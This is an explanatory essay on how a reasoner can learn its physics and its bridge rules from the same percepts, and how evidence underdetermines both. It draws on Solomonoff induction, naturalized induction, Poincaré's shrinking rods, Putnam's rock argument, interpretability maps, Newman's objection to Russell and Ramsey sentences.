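# Can a reasoner learn its senses and its physics together? Underdetermination of world models and bridge rules

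## What is a bridge rule, and why would a reasoner have to learn one?

A world model is a body of beliefs about what the world contains and how it changes. Scientists hold world models, and engineers build machines that learn them. Both scientists and machines observe the world only through data, such as readings on a dial or pixels from a camera, so they also need beliefs about how the world produces that data. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies idealised reasoners, call such a belief a bridge rule. Philosophers of science have worried for over a century about a related problem called underdetermination, which is that the evidence may fit several theories that cannot all be true. The two subjects overlap when a reasoner has to learn its world model and its bridge rule from the same data, because a mistake in one can then mask a mistake in the other.

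A percept is one item of the data, in whatever format the reasoner receives it. The physics is the part of a hypothesis that specifies what states the world can be in and how they change. The word covers the rules of a toy world of coloured grid cells as well as quantum field theory. The bridge rule specifies which percept the reasoner has when the world is in a given state.

### Atoms and colours

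Suppose a hypothesis describes the world as a cloud of atoms with particular positions and velocities, and the next percept is "blue". We can't tell from the atoms alone whether the hypothesis predicted this, because "blue" doesn't appear in a list of positions and velocities. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), which presents ideas of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this a type error, the programmer's term for an attempt to compare two things of different kinds. Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising beliefs, favours a hypothesis according to how probable it made the percept that actually came. Until something links positions to colours, the hypothesis gives "blue" no probability, so the percept can't count for or against it.

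A reasoner needs a bridge rule even if it describes the world and its percepts in the same words. If it called its hypothetical grid cells cyan and yellow, like its percepts, it would still have to specify whether a cyan cell gives a cyan percept. Bensinger gives an example in which the gap between percepts and hardware looks as small as it could be. A machine can decode its visual field into ones and zeros, and it has seen under a microscope that each of its transistors has two states, positive and negative voltage. It still has to work out whether positive voltage is the 1 or the 0.

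In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger observed that learning takes two processes, perception to supply new information and belief to be revised by it. A reasoner without perception could never change its beliefs, and one without beliefs would have no memory or expectations. A reasoner with both but no bridge between them would keep receiving percepts without ever revising its beliefs.

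### Solomonoff induction

The best-known ideal of learning from data has no separate bridge rule. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Soares (2015) summarizes it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the reasoner must state the probability that it will be a 1. The reasoner starts with every possible computer program that prints bits and gives each program p the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits in some fixed language, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a bit arrives, the reasoner discards every program that printed a different bit at that position. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 there and divides by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

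Suppose only three programs exist. An 8-bit program prints zeros forever, a 10-bit program alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and a 12-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. The percepts so far are 0, 1, 0, 1. The first program had the largest weight at the start, but the second percept ruled it out. The other two match all four percepts. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so the reasoner expects a 0 next with probability 80%. If the next percept is 0, only the alternating program remains.

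No computer can carry out the full procedure, because it ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing another bit. The procedure is still very strong as an ideal. Soares cites Solomonoff's 1978 result that if the bits come from any computable probability distribution, the procedure's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

That theorem is about percepts, though. A surviving program may well contain something like a universe. It might compute the state of every particle at time t, find a certain memory cell in a certain simulated machine, and print the bit stored there. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* made this case for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. If S(t) is the state of the universe and f is the operation that reads off the machine's input, the program prints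 f(S(t)), and f acts as a bridge rule although nobody put one in. This is right, but the procedure weighs the program as a whole, and nothing in the program marks where S ends and f begins. A shorter program that printed the same bits without simulating any particles would get more weight.

### Naturalized induction

Between 2013 and 2015 Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that the problem lay in the ideal itself and that no amount of computing power would remove it. In a comment under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Yudkowsky said that Solomonoff induction will not work as a conceptual foundation. In Solomonoff's set-up, the reasoner and the environment are separate processes, connected only by a channel that carries bits. A real reasoner is made of the same stuff as the things it reasons about. Its percepts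 are events in a chip or a brain, and heat, damage or an upgrade can change how they are produced, or stop them.

Bensinger called such walled-off reasoners "Cartesian", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. He called the missing theory naturalized induction, after naturalism, the view that minds are part of nature. In his summary for the sequence *Naturalized Induction* (2020), he asks for a method of learning that treats the reasoner, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes exist. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later made much the same distinction between "dualistic" and "embedded" agents. Their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the lack of well-defined input and output channels as one mark of an embedded agent.

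Soares argues against trimming Solomonoff's procedure to a size that could run inside a universe, because the reasoner would then give probability zero to its own existence. If the reasoner considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between one percept and the next, it needs more than t steps per percept to run them all. A program for any world that contains the reasoner must therefore also take more than t steps per percept, so the reasoner does not consider it.

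Soares did not claim to have the replacement, and he left three questions open: which possible worlds the reasoner should consider (and what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm), how to score the reasoner's success when the world can alter the reasoner, and which worlds should start with more weight. Some years later, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel offered a full formal theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

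Some readers doubted that the distinction was so fundamental. One of them objected under *Bridge Collapse* that a reasoner of the old kind can represent its own destruction as a state of the world from which it can never again reach its goals, and that people start out as intuitive dualists and revise the view when the evidence comes in. Bensinger granted the first point. He wrote that if some crude patch made the flaw harmless, there would be no need to give up Solomonoff induction, but he was not confident that anyone could find one patch for every case. They disagree mostly about how such a machine would behave. The proposal that bears on learning is more modest and does not depend on who is right. It gives a hypothesis two parts, a world and a bridge from that world to the percepts, and lets evidence bear on both.

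### Why not write the rule in by hand?

The engineers who build a machine know a lot about its camera, so they could give the machine a bridge axiom, Bensinger's term for a bridge rule that it cannot doubt or adjust. The alternative is a bridge hypothesis, a bridge rule that the machine holds with some probability and revises like any other belief.

Bensinger's first reason against the axiom is that the designers are not certain of it. To state exactly how percepts arise from the physical world, they would have to know the final physics, and they do not. Making the machine certain of their guess does not make the guess more accurate. Aristotle, for example, thought the brain cooled the blood, and people learned otherwise only by using microscopes and dissecting other people's brains. Soares similarly argues that a theory of learning should not presuppose today's science, because the world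 looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries. Both arguments describe the same problem, because a bridge axiom has to describe physical states in the terms of some physics. If the reasoner comes to reject that physics, the axiom connects its percepts to things it no longer believes in.

The other reason is that hardware changes: someone replaces a sensor, or a lens yellows with age. Suppose a robot holds as an axiom that a yellow percept means a yellow surface. When the lens yellows, the robot cannot attribute the change to the lens. It has to conclude that the walls, the sky and its own arm have all changed colour, and then find laws of nature under which this happens. A robot with a bridge hypothesis can consider both explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes them. Bensinger also raises the harder case of a mind that extends its visual system onto new hardware and begins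 to have new kinds of percepts, which no list of rules written in advance would cover.

A machine needs bridge rules for more than its cameras. It may sense how much of its own memory is in use, which is evidence about the world, because the world must contain a machine with at least that much memory. Bridge rules can also link a decision to the movement that follows. The designers would have to get all of these rules right at the start, and the rules would have to stay right.

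So the reasoner has to learn its bridge rule, but this freedom lets it adopt an odd rule in order to simplify its physics. Bensinger illustrated the problem with a small grid world in which a slightly odder bridge rule allows much simpler laws of nature. He thought that some limit on the complexity of bridge rules was needed to keep such tradeoffs in check.

### One hypothesis in two parts

Write T for the physics, including the state in which the world begins, and B for the bridge rule. The pair (T, B) is a joint hypothesis. In the simplest case nothing happens by chance: T takes each state to the next, B takes each state to a percept, and the percept at time t is

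o_t = B(s_t), where s_t = T(s_(t−1)).

If chance enters on either side, T gives probabilities to whole histories of states and B gives probabilities to percepts in each state. The probability of a run of percepts is then a sum over every history that could lie behind it:

P(o_1 … o_n | T, B) = Σ T(s_1 … s_n) × B(o_1 | s_1) × … × B(o_n | s_n).

The states s_1 to s_n are latent, meaning that they are assumed in the model but the reasoner never observes them directly. Summing over them gives a single number, called the likelihood, for the combination of T and B. The percepts bear on the hypothesis only through this likelihood, which is defined for T and B together and not for either alone.

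By Bayes' rule, the odds between two joint hypotheses after the evidence equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. If every possible sequence of percepts has the same probability under both (T, B) and (T′, B′), the two are observationally equivalent. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so evidence never changes the odds, and any preference the reasoner has between the two comes from its prior odds.

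Philosophers described this general problem long before anyone posed it for machines. Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis in physics makes predictions only together with other hypotheses or background beliefs, and W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. An astronomer who finds a planet out of place, for example, may blame the theory of its orbit or the theory of the telescope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which summarizes their point, calls this holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit the same evidence. A reasoner that learns T and B together faces holist underdetermination whenever a prediction fails, and can face contrastive underdetermination even when every prediction succeeds.

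### Temporary and permanent underdetermination

How serious this underdetermination is depends on whether more data would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but allows one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and so on. Each combination has a different number of pieces of fruit, so a count would settle which one was bought. Philosophers usually call this temporary kind of underdetermination "transient". PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, traces the discussion to Lawrence Sklar in 1975 and its revival to Kyle Stanford in 2001. A reasoner can deal with transient underdetermination by waiting for more data or building a better sensor.

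Underdetermination is permanent when no percept could ever decide between the hypotheses. *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), a lecture outline, gives the traditional view that theories are empirically equivalent when they have the same class of empirical consequences. Observational equivalence applies this idea to joint hypotheses of physics and bridge rule, because a physics without a bridge rule has no consequences for percepts. Two theories of the world may be equivalent under one pair of bridge rules and easy to tell apart under another. The definition must also cover every sequence of percepts the reasoner could receive, including those from instruments that nobody has built yet. Otherwise a temporary shortage of evidence would count as permanent underdetermination.

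Permanent underdetermination can still be harmless. Suppose a world consists of black and white cells, and the reasoner sees black as cyan and white as yellow. If we swap black and white in the starting state, the laws and the bridge rule, every percept stays the same. In symbols, if π is the swap, the laws T become T′ = πTπ⁻¹ and the bridge rule B becomes B′ = Bπ⁻¹, and each π⁻¹ cancels the π next to it when we compute the percepts. No evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses, but that seems not to matter, since they differ only in which label goes with which kind of cell.

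Statisticians call a model identifiable up to a transformation when unlimited data would determine everything about it except for a stated family of changes. In the example, the family has one member, the swap. In other cases it might contain every change of coordinates, or every stretching and bending of the space of states, and the data would then determine much less. In the extreme case, the family covers every possible physics. The reasoner would then know which percepts follow which but nothing about a world behind them, which would be a problem if it had goals about things it never observes. The main question is therefore how large the family is when neither T nor B is known beforehand, and whether unlimited percepts can determine T, B, both, or neither.

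## How can a flexible bridge rule fit almost any physics?

The grid world in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* is small enough to work through by hand. An imaginary reasoner called Cai receives percepts made of four colours each, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta. It has had four percepts so far:

CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY.

Cai assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a 3 by 3 grid. Every tile is white, grey or black, and what happens to a tile depends only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai assumes that its four colours come from its four neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east, and it never sees the corners.

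### Cai's two hypotheses

Hypothesis A has a simple colour code, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but its laws are more awkward. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, but stays black if it touches a third white tile.

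Hypothesis B keeps only the first law. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, so every grey tile that touches a white one turns white and every white tile that touches a grey one turns grey. Nothing else changes. With only this law, the hypothesis needs an exception in the colour code, under which a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would.

The table shows both hypotheses step by step. W is white, G is grey and K is black. Slashes separate the three rows of the grid, from top to bottom.

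| Step | Grid under A | Grid under B | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WWW / WKG / KKK | WWW / WKG / KKK | CYYM |
| 2 | WWG / WKW / KKK | WWG / WKW / KKK | CYYY |
| 3 | WKW / WKG / KKK | WGW / WKG / KKK | CYCM |
| 4 | WWG / WKW / KKK | GWG / WKW / KKK | CYYY |
| 5 | WKW / WKG / KKK | WGW / GKG / KKK | CYCM under A, CMCM under B |

The two grids are the same for the first two steps. At step 3 the northern tile is black under A and grey under B, but the exception in B's colour code makes the grey look cyan, so Cai can't tell the difference. At step 4 the only difference is in the upper left corner, where Cai can't look. By step 5 the grey from that corner has reached the western tile, and Cai should see magenta there if B is true and yellow if A is true.

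Both hypotheses fit the first four percepts perfectly, but the fifth will refute at least one of them, so this underdetermination is temporary.

### One more exception

Suppose the fifth percept is CYCM. Hypothesis B is now false as it stands, but Cai could keep B's simple law by adding a second exception to the colour code, that a grey tile to the west looks yellow. B then matches A on the fifth percept and every later one, because A's grid alternates between two states from step 3 on, and B's does the same from step 4 on. Both hypotheses predict CYYY and CYCM in turn.

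Bensinger does not take his example this far, but his rules imply that A and the amended B are observationally equivalent even though they describe different worlds. The upper left corner is always white under A but turns grey at every other step under the amended B. If Cai cared about that corner, it could not learn from its percepts which description was right.

If the fifth percept is CMCM instead, Cai can't keep A's physics in the same way. Under A, the grid is the same at steps 3 and 5, so a bridge rule that depends only on the grid must assign the same percept at both steps. Cai saw CYCM at step 3, so it would have to see CYCM again at step 5. To keep A's laws, Cai would need a different starting state or a bridge rule that depends on something besides the grid, such as the time.

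### Poincaré's shrinking rods

Cai can only sit and watch, and one might hope that a reasoner with measuring instruments would do better. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), described a world in which instruments do not help. It lies inside a sphere of radius R. At a distance r from the centre the absolute temperature is proportional to R² − r², so the centre is warmest and the surface is at absolute zero. The length of every body is proportional to its temperature, whatever it is made of, and a body that moves takes on the temperature of its new surroundings at once. A rod of length L₀ at the centre therefore has the length

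L(r) = L₀ × (1 − r²/R²)

at a distance r from it.

A flat slice through the centre is a disc, and we set R to 1. A surveyor has rods that are each 0.001 long at the centre. She lays them end to end from the centre out to a circle, and then all the way round it.

| Distance r of the circle | Length of a rod there, compared with the centre | Rods from centre to circle | Rods round the circle | Second count divided by first |
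|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 635 | 6.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 549 | 4,189 | 7.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1,472 | 29,762 | 20.2 |

In flat space the last column should be 2π, or about 6.28, for every circle. To explain her results, the surveyor can suppose either that space is flat and her rods shrink as she carries them outwards, or that the rods are rigid and space is hyperbolic, which means it is curved so that a circle has a larger circumference for its radius than it would in flat space. Both accounts give the same count for every line she could measure. The number of rods from the centre to the circle is 500 × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. Her steps shrink too, so she never reaches the edge, and the world seems infinite to her.

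Poincaré had to rule out several experiments to get this result. If metal shrank more than wood, the surveyor could detect the shrinking by comparing a metal rod with a wooden one, so Poincaré gives all bodies the same rate of expansion. A beam of light might also show which lines are really straight, so he makes the refractive index inversely proportional to R² − r². Light then travels along circular arcs, which are also the shortest paths as measured by the rods. The inhabitants' limbs change size by the same law, and parts that were in contact stay in contact, so neither touch nor sight reveals the change. If any of these experiments could have revealed it, the underdetermination might have been only temporary.

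Part of this tradeoff is within the physics, since a law about temperature is a physical law. The bridge rule changes too. If space is flat, a count of n short rods near a point at distance r corresponds to a length of n × (1 − r²) central rods, and if space is curved, it corresponds to a length of n. Intermediate accounts, in which space curves less and the rods shrink less, fit just as well.

Poincaré concluded that we can learn from experiment which geometry is most convenient, but not which is truest. He thought people from our world would keep using Euclid's geometry if they were moved there, while the natives would prefer another. On his view, the two accounts differ about as much as two languages do, and not knowing which geometry is truest is as harmless as not knowing which cells to call black. Someone who thinks space has a shape of its own will say the surveyor is missing a fact.

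### A counter and a table

Poincaré had to choose his temperature law carefully, but no such care is needed if the bridge rule can be any table at all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the construction in 1988 for a different purpose, to show that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them.

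Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument before criticizing it. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Over seven successive minutes, it goes through states s₁ to s₇. Putnam wants to show that the rock implements a machine that runs through ABABABA, so he defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Under these definitions, the rock goes through A and B in the right order.

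With percepts in place of the machine's states, this becomes a recipe for bridge rules. Take any physics that passes through n different states, and let a table assign to each state the percept that came at that moment:

B(s₁) = o₁, B(s₂) = o₂, …, B(sₙ) = oₙ.

A counter is about the simplest physics that a flexible bridge rule can fit to a sequence of percepts. Suppose the percepts are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the whole world is a counter that goes from 1 to 5.

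| State of the counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept in the table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This joint hypothesis gives the five percepts probability 1. If they had been 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the same counter would have fitted with a different table. Each of the 32 possible five-bit strings has its own table, so the counter carries no information about the percepts. The percepts are also no evidence for the counter in particular, because a stone at five successive heights or a rock at five successive minutes would have fitted them equally well. For every physics T with enough states, some bridge rule B makes P(o₁ … oₙ | T, B) equal to 1, so a reasoner that may pick B freely after seeing the percepts has no evidence for preferring one such T to another.

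The physics still needs at least as many states as there are distinct percepts, because the world must be in different states whenever two percepts differ. If the world is in a different state for each percept in the sequence, the recipe always works. If states repeat, it works only if the percepts repeat with them. A world that consists of one lamp switching on and off can produce 0101, but no table can produce 0110 from it, because the lamp is in the same state at the first and third moments while the percepts differ. CMCM would have ruled out A's physics for the same reason. A similar count of objects appears in a theorem by the mathematician Max Newman about how little the structure of a theory can tell us.

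When a reasoner can act, a counter alone is not enough, because what the reasoner perceives depends on what it does, while the counter runs through the same states regardless. Chalmers raises this objection against Putnam, then shows how to get around it by adding a memory that goes into a different state for every possible history of inputs. The table then needs more rows. With two possible actions at each step, it needs one for each of the 1,024 histories of ten actions, plus rows for the shorter histories. A physics that only records the reasoner's actions has enough states for this.

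Chalmers eventually addresses this by requiring the machine's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the parts do. Very few physical systems meet this requirement for a complicated machine. A similar requirement for a bridge rule would be that each part of a percept comes from its own part of the world, as Cai's four colours come from four tiles. A rule that met this requirement could still contain exceptions like the ones about northern and western greys.

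Researchers studying what a neural network computes face the same difficulty. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's internal states. They test the map by copying part of the internal state from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. One of the assumptions is that different inputs put the network into different internal states, which is the counting condition again. In experiments on identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object, they found maps that passed the test every time on untrained language models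 with random weights.

Many researchers limit this flexibility by allowing only linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's internal states that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Tests that use this map then make the model appear to choose the verb by gender. They also found such spurious features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

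### The apricot and the copy

Bensinger warned that a reasoner with no limit on its bridge rules could justify believing in a universe made of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. One atom might stand for the sight of a wet street and the next for the taste of coffee, just as each row did in the example of the counter and table. An apricot has more than 10²⁴ atoms, enough for a lifetime of experiences, and a universe made of a single peach would fit those experiences equally well.

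The bridge rule can also be an address instead of a table. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, treats a complete theory as a pair of programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts an observer's data from it. He suggests a deliberately absurd universe made by writing the counting numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joining them into one sequence, 11011100101… Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in this sequence. If we code the whole history of our universe as a finite string, the sequence contains that too, so a program of a line or two generates a "universe" that contains everything anyone will ever observe.

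The reasoner can't work out its place in the sequence from its past percepts. The percepts 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 first appear at the 24th digit, followed by 0. They appear again at the 37th, followed by 1, and at infinitely many other places. Hutter points out that to locate our universe in the sequence, we would have to specify the entire string that describes it, and he calls the result "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything".

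Bensinger also saw a failure in insisting on the simplest possible bridge rule, though doing so would let a reasoner avoid all this. Under that rule, whatever the reasoner experiences exists exactly as experienced. Cai's world would then contain only four patches of colour, with no tiles, and its laws would have to take one set of patches directly to the next.

Such laws can't refer to anything hidden. If the world consists only of the current percept and its laws are deterministic, the same percept must always lead to the same next percept. Cai saw CYYY at step 2 and CYCM after it, so it would have to expect CYCM after the second CYYY as well. If CMCM came instead, no such law could account for it, whereas Hypothesis B explains it by a grey tile in a corner that Cai can't see. A robot with such a bridge rule would also have to believe that the room vanishes whenever it closes its shutter,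 and it would need a law of nature to explain why the same furniture comes back each time the shutter opens.

### The missing row

The table recipe can fit any past percepts, but it doesn't predict the next one. When the counter reaches 6, the table in the example has no entry for it. The reasoner can add "6 gives 0" or "6 gives 1", and both versions fit the first five percepts perfectly. Hutter makes the same point about theories in general, noting that for any model, someone can construct another that agrees with it about the past but makes different predictions from some chosen year onwards.

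Chalmers's main complaint about Putnam's rock applies here. Putnam showed that the rock matches one particular run of the machine, but not that it would follow the machine's rules in other circumstances. A record of past percepts is only one run, so the recipe can fit it. But a prediction concerns a state that has not come up yet, and a table fitted to the record does not cover that state.

Guessing the later rows doesn't help for long. If a reasoner tosses a coin for each of the next ten entries, all ten will match the percepts about once in a thousand tries. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* made a similar argument about a reasoner that believes it is a certain rock, based on a long, arbitrary code linking the rock's atoms to the reasoner's experiences. The code would fail within a few steps, and the reasoner would then have to give up the belief or keep lengthening the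 code with a patch after every new percept.

But a rule could also fill in the rows. When the counter is at t, the bridge rule runs a good forecasting program and reads off its t-th output. The joint hypothesis then predicts new percepts exactly as well as that program does, without patching, even though the bridge rule contains the whole predictor and the physics is only a counter.

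## Does the structure of a theory fix anything about the unobserved world?

Hardly anyone would believe that the world is only a counter, however well such a hypothesis predicts, because a counter seems to have the wrong structure. The world appears to have many parts that affect one another in an intricate pattern, and we might learn about this pattern from our percepts even if we learn nothing about what the parts are like. Bertrand Russell defended this view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927).

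Russell assumed that different percepts have different causes. If someone hears a rising scale, the stimuli reaching the ear must differ from note to note and form a series that corresponds to the series of pitches. From this we learn the order of the stimuli, but never what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what a blind man can learn about a picture from a description.

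Here, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that a relation holds between members of the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line when those two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

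### Any structure on any three things

Newman thought structure was important, but he objected to the claim that it is all we know about the hidden world. If all we know about a relation between hidden things is that it has structure W, then all we know about the hidden world is that some relation between the things in it has that structure. Any collection of things with enough members has such a relation.

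Take the Moon, a teapot and a horse. They form three pairs, and a two-way relation either holds or does not hold for each pair. If we ignore which object is which, there are only four possible structures, and the three objects have all of them:

| Structure | A relation that has it |
|---|---|
| No links | Holds for no pair |
| One link | Holds for Moon and teapot |
| A chain of two links | Holds for Moon and teapot, teapot and horse |
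| A triangle | Holds for every pair |

These relations are only lists of pairs, but Russell's own definition of a relation allowed any such list.

The same method works for larger structures. Newman describes four people in a ring: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. If we add the Eiffel Tower to our collection, the relation that holds for Moon and teapot, teapot and horse, horse and tower, and tower and Moon has the same structure. In general, let W be the structure of a relation R on a set D, and let X be any set with at least as many members. Assign to each member d of D a different member φ(d) of X, and define a new relation R* on X:

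R*(φ(x), φ(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds.

The chosen members of X now have the structure W, whatever they are. This can fail only if X has too few members. For example, four objects can't form a ring of five. So someone who knows only that the hidden world has the structure W knows only that it contains enough things to form W.

Newman thought physicists had discovered more than the number of hidden things. He took the question of whether matter consists of atoms to be about structure, and compared matter to the London Underground, which we can describe with a plan of each station and a map that shows every station as a dot. Physicists had to collect evidence to find out whether matter divides up in this way. On Russell's view, the atomic theory would have been true as long as there were enough hidden things.

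Newman showed that it is no defence to exclude relations that are mere lists of pairs. He called such relations "fictitious" because their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Suppose we want a star, in which one object is linked to each of three others. We already have a map of some structure that the four objects have, so we can use it to name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and links no other pair, so it forms the star without being a mere list. To exclude this relation as trivial, Russell would need to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, but he had said that we know nothing about hidden relations that could make one more important than another.

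Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of April 1928, which William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman reprint in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985). He wrote that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed it himself, and that he had not really meant to say that we know only structure, since he had always assumed that hidden events could be next to percepts in space and time. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2017) that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, which would change our picture of how Russell understood the challenge.

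### Replacing theoretical terms with variables

Newman's objection may look easy to avoid, because scientists never claim only that the world has a certain structure. Their theories also mention things we can observe, such as sparks and the needles on dials. In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to keep this observational part and reduce everything else to structure. Write a theory as Θ(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for its theoretical ones, such as "electron" or "charge". The Ramsey sentence of the theory replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

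∃X Θ(O, X).

In words, there is some X that relates to observable things, and to anything else in the theory, in the way the theory requires of T.

A panel has three lamps. The left and right lamps are shining and the middle one is dark. An engineer proposes that each lamp has its own battery behind the panel and shines exactly when its battery is full. The Ramsey sentence of this theory is that there is some property X of hidden things, and some relation Y between lamps and hidden things, such that Y pairs each lamp with its own hidden thing and a lamp shines exactly when its hidden thing has X.

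Suppose the lamps run on solar cells in plain view, and the only things behind the panel are a nail, a beetle and a pebble. The engineer's theory is false, because there are no batteries. But we can let Y pair the left lamp with the nail, the middle one with the beetle and the right one with the pebble, and let X be the property of being the nail or the pebble. The Ramsey sentence is then true.

The Ramsey sentence would be false if there were only two things behind the panel. It would also be false if the engineer had proposed that all the lamps share one battery, because then they would all shine or all be dark, and we can see that some shine while others are dark. So the Ramsey sentence can be false because of what we observe or how many hidden things there are, but not because there are no batteries.

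Demopoulos and Friedman argued that this is true in general. On their account, if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of mathematics, provided that the world contains the right number of things. The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), found that this was almost correct and proved an exact version. A model of a theory is a collection of objects and relations that makes the whole theory true. Ketland proved that the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that meets two requirements:

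- The observable part of the model matches the actual observable things and the relations between them, one for one.
- The hidden part of the model has as many members as the actual hidden world.

We prove the harder direction by reusing the construction with φ. We pair the model's hidden objects with the actual hidden objects, pair the observable ones the same way, and copy every relation across.

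The theorem assumes that the theory has finitely many axioms, that objects divide into observable and unobservable ones, and that "there is a relation" covers every possible set of pairs, triples and so on. Ketland doubts that the division of objects is a good one, but adopts it because the philosophers he criticizes rely on it.

Ketland's correction to the earlier result concerns theories that have only true consequences for observation and still don't fit what we observe. In his example from arithmetic, a theory implies, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks a certain property, but also implies that some number has the property. All of the theory's purely arithmetical consequences are true, but no model of it contains only the ordinary numbers. Ketland expects that a real case in science would depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things, so the correction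 probably doesn't matter to a reasoner with a finite run of percepts.

He also replaced relations between observable and hidden things, which he calls "mixed" or "bridge" relations, with variables, as we did with Y. This was his own decision, since he had seen no explicit discussion of them. Of the cases here, replacing them is closest to a reasoner that learns its physics and its bridge rule together, since neither is fixed beforehand.

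Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, objects that people who reduce the Ramsey sentence to a claim about the number of things ignore the central role of observation. He is right that the Ramsey sentence can be false if the theory doesn't fit the observations. But Russell wanted to know something about the world beyond the percepts, and by Ketland's theorem, the Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about the number of hidden things to the claim that the theory fits the observations. Raatikainen argues in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference* that replacing the theoretical terms may destroy inductive links between a theory and observation, so the Ramsey sentence may not even preserve everything that scientists use a theory for.

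### An ideal theory that cannot be false

Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning to attack realism itself. A realist thinks that even the best possible theory might be false, because the world could differ from the theory in ways that no observation would reveal. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, asks us to imagine a theory that is ideal by every standard people have for judging theories. He also supposes that it agrees with every observational fact about every observable thing, including facts that nobody ever checks. The argument then goes as follows:

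1. The theory is consistent. If we write it in first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" apply to objects but not to their properties, then by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's it has a model.
2. The theory has a name for each observable thing and agrees with all the observational facts. We can therefore take out the objects that represent observable things in the model and put the real ones in their place.
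3. We can choose a model with as many objects as the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* states the assumption behind this step, which is that the world is infinite and that it is infinite according to the theory too. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then supplies a model of the right infinite size.
4. We pair the remaining objects in the model with the remaining objects in the world and let each theoretical word refer to whatever the pairing gives it. The whole theory is now true of the world.

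This interpretation agrees with all the observations and makes the whole theory true. The realist will say that it is still the wrong interpretation of the words, and Putnam asks what more is required for an interpretation to be right. If nothing more is required, the ideal theory is true, and the realist's worry that it might be false makes no sense.

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes an easier version that only shuffles the objects we already talk about. Suppose we swap each cat with some cherry and each mat with some tree. We reinterpret "cat" to apply to the cherries swapped with cats, "mat" to apply to the trees swapped with mats, and "is on" to hold between a cherry and a tree whenever the matching cat is on the matching mat. "A cat is on a mat" is then true under the new interpretation exactly when it was under the old one. If we do this for every word, every sentence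 keeps its truth value.

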